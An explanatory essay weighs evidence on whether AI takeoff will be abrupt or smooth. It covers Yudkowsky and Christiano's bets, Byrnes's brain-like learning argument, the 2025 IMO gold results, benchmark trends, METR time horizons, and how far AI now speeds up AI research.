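In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky also described checking his confidence by asking what he thinks he knows and why, how worried he is about having to explain a failure afterwards, and how indignant he would feel if events contradicted his argument. As an example of something that would make him indignant, he gave banks charging negative interest on loans. A commenter replied that this had already happened briefly, and linked to a news story from that month. Checks like these can reveal that a forecaster doesn't really believe a claim, but feeling certain of a claim doesn't show that it is true.

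In the same discussion, a commenter predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without taking care over its goals and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky bet against this, accepting $10 in exchange for a promise to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if it happened. The bet favoured him if he thought the chance of having to pay was below 1%. He was willing to say what would prove him wrong, but nobody can check until a superintelligence exists, and by then the forecast is of little use.

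### An argument from how brains learn

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a new case for a very abrupt takeoff. He expects someone to find a more brain-like way for machines to learn, which would achieve far more than large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with far less computing power. He doesn't expect large language models themselves to become superintelligent.

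His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He thinks it uses more or less the same learning method throughout and starts with almost no knowledge, yet it can learn to see, speak and do science. The instructions for building the cortex and the rest of the body have to fit into about 25,000 genes, so he thinks the method must be fairly simple. Humans then invented farming, computers and rockets without any major change to the brain's design.

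Byrnes gives unusually specific guesses about what would follow:

| Question | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| When the new kind of AI will arrive | Probably in 5 to 25 years |
| Hardware needed to train it to human level | Something like one gaming graphics card |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time this would take | 0 to 2 years |

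Byrnes expects most of the work on a brain-like system to come before it does anything impressive. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks a method that can reach human level this way could go well beyond it with a little more work and training.

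His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He thinks that by the time such an AI was good enough at research to speed up its own development, it would already be close to superhuman at everything else. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of a takeoff that was already abrupt.

Christiano usually objects to forecasts like this by arguing that if a much better and very profitable method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare but gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases. He also points out that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. The suitcase is a weak comparison, because nobody was spending billions of dollars on better luggage. The mathematical example is better, since it shows that people can look hard for an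 idea and still not find it.

But a learning method that half works may be very useful, unlike most incomplete proofs. Christiano has also argued that developers would use the advantages of computers, such as speed and easy copying, to make up for weaknesses in earlier systems. They would then have useful AI well before it matched people at everything, and progress would be smoother. Byrnes answers that the new method would improve slowly only if something held it back for years, and he can't see what would.

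The brain's method might depend on many details that each take time to get right, even if the main idea is simple. It might also need much more hardware than Byrnes thinks. One reader pointed out that a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would fill more than 3,000 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. An AI may not need to copy every connection, as this calculation assumes, but Byrnes's figure is also a guess. The number of genes limits how complicated the instructions for a brain can be, but not how much computing it takes to follow them.

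If Byrnes is right, AI development today is much like evolution before humans. Developers are improving systems that lack an important ability, and a fairly simple change could make a huge difference. This would answer Christiano's objection to the evolutionary argument, but only if the missing method exists and developers don't find it gradually.

Part of Byrnes's forecast is easy to test. He said in 2025 that language models would never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. The abrupt rise is much harder to check in advance. He expects the new method to look unimportant until at most two years before superintelligence, so he would predict a long period without any sign of it. Someone who thinks no such method exists would predict the same, so such a period would be little evidence for either view.

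## What can be tested before a takeoff happens

Christiano wanted evidence that would arrive sooner. In 2021 he offered to bet with Yudkowsky on almost any question about AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky choose the question. Yudkowsky had been saying that events such as AlphaGo's victory should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. Christiano replied that they hadn't surprised him much, and that he and Yudkowsky should both write down forecasts in advance.

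Yudkowsky doubted that he and Christiano disagreed about the near future. He summarized his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Until late in either story, both men would forecast by extending straight-line trends wherever they could find them. If so, most of what happens before a takeoff is about equally likely on both views and provides little evidence for one over the other.

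Christiano accepted that this was possible, but said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't look back in five years and claim that the world had gone his way. Christiano based his expectations about advanced AI on beliefs he also used for ordinary forecasts, so anyone could check them. If Yudkowsky's expectations had no bearing on any question that could be answered early, Christiano thought that was an important difference between them.

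### The search for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed romantic chatbots, self-driving cars and machine translation. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. Yudkowsky could imagine a sudden jump in how many people used it, but he had no firm view about revenue.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, GPT-3 was on the existing trend or a little ahead of it. But a commenter pointed out that nobody had used that trend to predict which new abilities would appear, or when. Yudkowsky wrote that people could have done so only if they had watched AI develop on a few other planets. Christiano answered that he would happily forecast benchmark scores, jobs or revenue,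 and asked Yudkowsky to propose something else if those were the wrong measures.

In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano offered a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, for total growth of at least 46%. But he saw that such a bet could hardly pay Yudkowsky while the money was still of much use to him, because Yudkowsky would win early only if events moved so fast that four such years were clearly no longer possible.

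Many small bets would have avoided this problem. Christiano imagined eight independent events, each of which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky 12%. If none happened, the likelihood ratio would be two to one in Christiano's favour, which is one bit of evidence. If exactly one happened, it would be about 1.6 to one in Yudkowsky's favour. So even eight clear disagreements might yield only about one bit, and the two men had trouble finding more than one such disagreement.

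### The Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about how soon an AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8% of contestants win gold. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of this by the end of 2025, and Christiano at first gave less than 4%. Christiano raised his figure to 8% after he looked at recent contests and found that solving four problems was sometimes enough for gold. He kept the 4% for the harder task of solving the year's hardest problem.

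*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's 8% probability that an AI would win gold and Yudkowsky's higher figure, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. A gold medal would therefore favor Yudkowsky by log₂(16/8), or one bit of evidence, while no gold would favor Christiano by log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano's first estimate was 4%, and with that figure a medal would have favored Yudkowsky by two bits. Christiano raised his estimate after looking at old contests, which halved the maximum evidence the bet could provide.

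In July 2025, models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that a version of DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, but it had not officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Three former medallists graded its answers instead. Neither model solved the sixth problem.

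The question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on the prediction market Manifold, would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming the result, so Yudkowsky won his one bit. The models failed at the hardest problem, as Christiano had expected, but Yudkowsky had given no separate figure for it, so neither man won anything on that forecast.

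Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. This implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3, or 1.2 bits of evidence. He added that he would change his mind less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and it didn't solve them. He also didn't think the bet tested his main claim, that progress is smooth in fields where many people compete, because few people had invested in AI that proves theorems. There was also hardly any trend to extrapolate.

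One commenter thought that even a factor of two was far too large an update, since neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested 1.05, or about 0.07 bits. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another commenter had given gold a 30% chance from a feeling that it would be easier than most people thought, and that forecast beat Yudkowsky's by 0.9 bits without any theory of takeoff. Someone who expected fast but smooth progress could have been just as confident of gold, so the medal is better evidence about speed than about abruptness.

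AI's mathematical ability may not even have jumped. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal reflected only incremental progress. It cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five problems that the models solved from 5 to 25 and the sixth at 50. Google had already announced in May that Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. The table compares the 2025 results with those of DeepMind's specialized systems a year earlier.

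| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 4 | 5 |
| Rating of the hardest problem solved | 40 | 25 |
| Time taken | Two to three days | Within the contest's time limit |
| Form of the problems | Experts translated them into a formal language | Ordinary language |

AI got worse as measured by the hardest problem it solved, but only because the 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50 for difficulty. It improved enormously in speed and in independence from experts. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since the models wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap and had only one attempt at each.

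The medal still came earlier than most forecasters expected. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces the median dates that forecasters had given for it:

| Date of forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 22 years | 4 years |
| July 2022 | 7 years | 3 years |
| July 2023 | 5 years | 2 years |
| July 2024 | 2 years | 1 year |

In 2021 Yudkowsky complained that sceptics keep ruling out an achievement for the next five or ten years until shortly before it happens. He thought people could rarely rule anything out more than about two years ahead. These forecasts fit his complaint, because forecasters overestimated the wait every time. They still gave some warning, because by July 2024 the typical forecaster expected the medal within about two years.

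### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a reader went through the whole Hanson-Yudkowsky debate and scored the predictions that had strong evidence for or against them by then. For each prediction, the reader asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by later events, which is an informal version of a likelihood ratio.

| Question | Whose view did better | What it bears on |
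|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand, be a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | How people build AI |
| Would designed AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | How people build AI |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Whether one project gets far ahead |
| Could developers easily use an improvement to one AI in another? | Hanson, who said yes | Whether one project gets far ahead |
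| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who gave more weight to computing power | How suddenly AI could improve |

The reader concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall. But only the last question is directly about abruptness. The two questions about sharing are about who would lead, and an abrupt rise could just as well happen across a whole industry.

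Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind about as clever as a human's, and that perhaps one from 1996 could too. If so, an AI that discovered the right algorithms could improve enormously without new hardware. But from 2012 to 2020, the computing power used for machine learning doubled every six months, a rise of about 65,000 times, and the reader thought this growth had nearly always been key to better performance.

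Some commenters objected that better algorithms had mattered too. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have got pretty far with today's papers and their own computers. Yudkowsky has said that AI uses so much computing power because of researchers' limitations, not a basic fact about computer science. Years of progress through hardware can't refute this, because they would look the same whether or not there is a method that needs far less computing power. Hanson's success is therefore good evidence about what has driven progress so far, but weaker evidence against the kind of abrupt takeoff Byrnes expects.

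People also disagreed about the scores. Christiano scored the question about sharing knowledge in Yudkowsky's favor, because companies mostly train each new system without reusing the old one. The reader had scored it in Hanson's favor, because developers often adapt a trained model to new tasks and can sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers. Both descriptions are accurate, but in 2008 neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had specified how much sharing would count as easy.

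### One leap and one steady rise

Measurements avoid some of these arguments, but they can also support opposite conclusions. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

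Over the same months, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, kept rising at about 15 points a year. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra. The index stayed close to its pace since 2024, even during the half-year when the ARC-AGI-3 score went from almost nothing to more than half.

Much of the difference comes from how tests work. A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-curve as ability improves. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem start at 1 to 200 and triple every month:

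| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 12% | 29% | 55% | 78% | 92% |

The odds grow at a constant rate throughout, but the score seems to take off around month 3. Four months before the table starts, the score would have been 0.006%, too small to distinguish from zero with any test.

The real scores are close to this pattern. Between March and July, the odds implied by the best score rose 86-fold, or roughly threefold a month. Between July and September, they rose 3.9-fold in six weeks, or about 2.7-fold a month. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, and luck can easily distort a score as low as 0.5%. Even so, the leap needn't reflect any break in the growth of the underlying ability.

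The index is also smoother because it covers many tests, so a leap in one kind of ability has only a small effect on the total. People design new tests around things that AI can't yet do, so scores tend to start near zero and can rise quickly once AI companies work on the tests. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky would expect this, so the rise in the ARC-AGI-3 score hardly favours either view. We also can't measure that rise as a discontinuity, because the test had no earlier trend to compare it with.

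Part of a leap in scores can come from how people run the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats this as the figure to compare with other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The 37-point difference is larger than the gain from July to September.

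Yudkowsky's point about GPT-3 also applies here. If the ability to do AI research without people appears as suddenly as the ability to solve ARC-AGI-3, people can't use a smooth index to prepare for it unless they know the index level at which it appears. Christiano could reply that the early part of an S-curve provides a warning. In the table, a forecaster who saw the score reach 4.3% and knew that the odds were tripling could predict that it would soon pass 50%, but would have less than three months' notice.

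### When the trend itself speeds up

Epoch AI found one break in the index, in April 2024. The best score rose about 90% faster after that date than before, going from about eight points a year to fifteen. This acceleration is real, but tiny compared with the one that either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected.

Recursive self-improvement probably didn't cause it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company first wrote their code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that could write and edit whole files. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic added to its software. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%, yet the index was rising at about the same rate as before.

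If writing code had been the main limit on progress, the index should have sped up a second time. It didn't, which is some evidence that the limit was something else, such as computing power or the choice of what to try. The evidence is weak because nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 on the index is as hard as going from 130 to 140. If each step is harder than the last, AI could be contributing more and more even though the index rises at a constant pace.

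METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses a scale with clearer units. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
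| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at about 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days using data since 2023, and 89 days using data since 2024. Two months later, it corrected an error in its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are around four months.

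A forecaster who started from GPT-4 and assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months would have expected it to be less than two hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was about a year and a half ahead of that trend. This lead is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, but that threshold suits technologies that take decades to double. Ten years of doubling every seven months would multiply the time horizon by more than 100,000.

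The shorter doubling times could mean that growth sped up once, around 2024, or that it has been accelerating all along, following a hyperbolic curve. Either would make the later part of the record steeper than the record as a whole. After a single speed-up, the doubling time would stay at about four months, whereas on a hyperbolic curve it would keep shrinking.

METR can't yet tell whether AI development is smooth or abrupt, because it considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly all of these tasks could have a true horizon of 20 hours or 200. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from 16 hours, it will reach a full month of work, about 170 hours, in a little over a year. To check this, METR would need tasks that take skilled people weeks.

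Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky predicted these figures, but the long steady stretch is closer to what Christiano described. In a September 2021 discussion that he published with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano expected AI systems to improve gradually on measures such as how long they take to do a task and how good the result is. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether such a measure would capture the change in quality that many people felt. Time horizons partly answer his question, though only for tasks that people can define and time.

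### How much AI speeds up AI research

In the same discussion, Christiano said that researchers could measure how well AI systems make further AI progress without human input, and that he expected this ability to improve steadily too. Yudkowsky expected partial success to have little effect. He compared it to inventing a self-replicating organism, where 95% of the technology doesn't provide even 10% of the impact.

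Companies have since begun to publish figures. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of it Claude led. That month it also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, people would still do the other 74% at their usual speed, so research would speed up by a factor of at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

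A share of work can't exceed 100%, so it may follow an S-curve, as test scores do. The odds corresponding to Claude's share rose at least 35-fold in six months. If they rose 35-fold again, Claude would lead about 92% of the work by February 2027, and by the same calculation research could go up to 13 times as fast. A curve drawn through two points isn't very reliable, but the possibility of such a rise means that the absence of a twofold speed-up in September 2026 is weak evidence about the following year.

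If Claude really contributes a quarter of the research, that is much more than Yudkowsky's 2021 account would lead us to expect before a takeoff, and it would count in Christiano's favour. The lack of a large acceleration favours neither man, because Christiano expected a modest effect from partial automation and Yudkowsky expected almost none.

However, AI may take over the easiest work first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The comparison comes from a common remark that today's agents contribute to research on their own but only pick the low-hanging fruit.

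Suppose a program has ten possible improvements. The easiest takes a person one hour, the next takes two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55 hours. An agent that can make only the five easiest makes half of the improvements but saves just 15 hours, or 27% of the work. Making the agent faster saves no more of those hours unless it can also make the harder improvements. So a count of what AI produces can overstate how much it speeds up research, and increasing an agent's speed may matter less than enabling it to solve harder problems.

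METR has tried to measure this directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% of extra speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, though METR considers the figure very uncertain.

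METR then had six AI models work separately on a version of the training code that people had already improved 78 times, with a budget of up to $10,000. Human contributors would have made the training about 4% faster for that money, but the models made only small contributions. The test is demanding because people had already found most of the easy improvements, but it resembles research at a leading company more closely than a test on unimproved code would.

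OpenAI's researchers spend heavily on coding agents. Willison (2026) reproduced a company chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 by June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

At the hourly rate METR assumed, $600 pays for four hours of a person's work. Spending quadrupled within about two months, which is abrupt, but it could have done so without faster progress. A new model can cost more to run, and researchers may give it tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If progress had also quadrupled, that would be strong evidence of feedback, but the chart doesn't show whether it did.

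To forecast from such figures, we also need to know how quickly ideas get harder to find. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that its models are meant to help determine whether AI's capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, should be expected to accelerate. Measurements of AI's contribution could show how far automation has gone, but not whether r is above 1, as it must be for automated research to keep accelerating.

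The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, we would expect models to be improving at this kind of work, so flat results are evidence that an explosion has not already begun.

Flat results are much weaker evidence against a takeoff that begins later than against one already under way. Suppose a year of flat results has a 30% chance if AI improves at research steadily, as Christiano expected, and a 60% chance on Yudkowsky's account. Naam's finding would then be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's account, even though Naam offered it as a reason to doubt an explosion. The ratio of the two probabilities would be closer to one if the tasks were too hard for any model so far, because even steady progress looks flat at the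 bottom of an S-curve.
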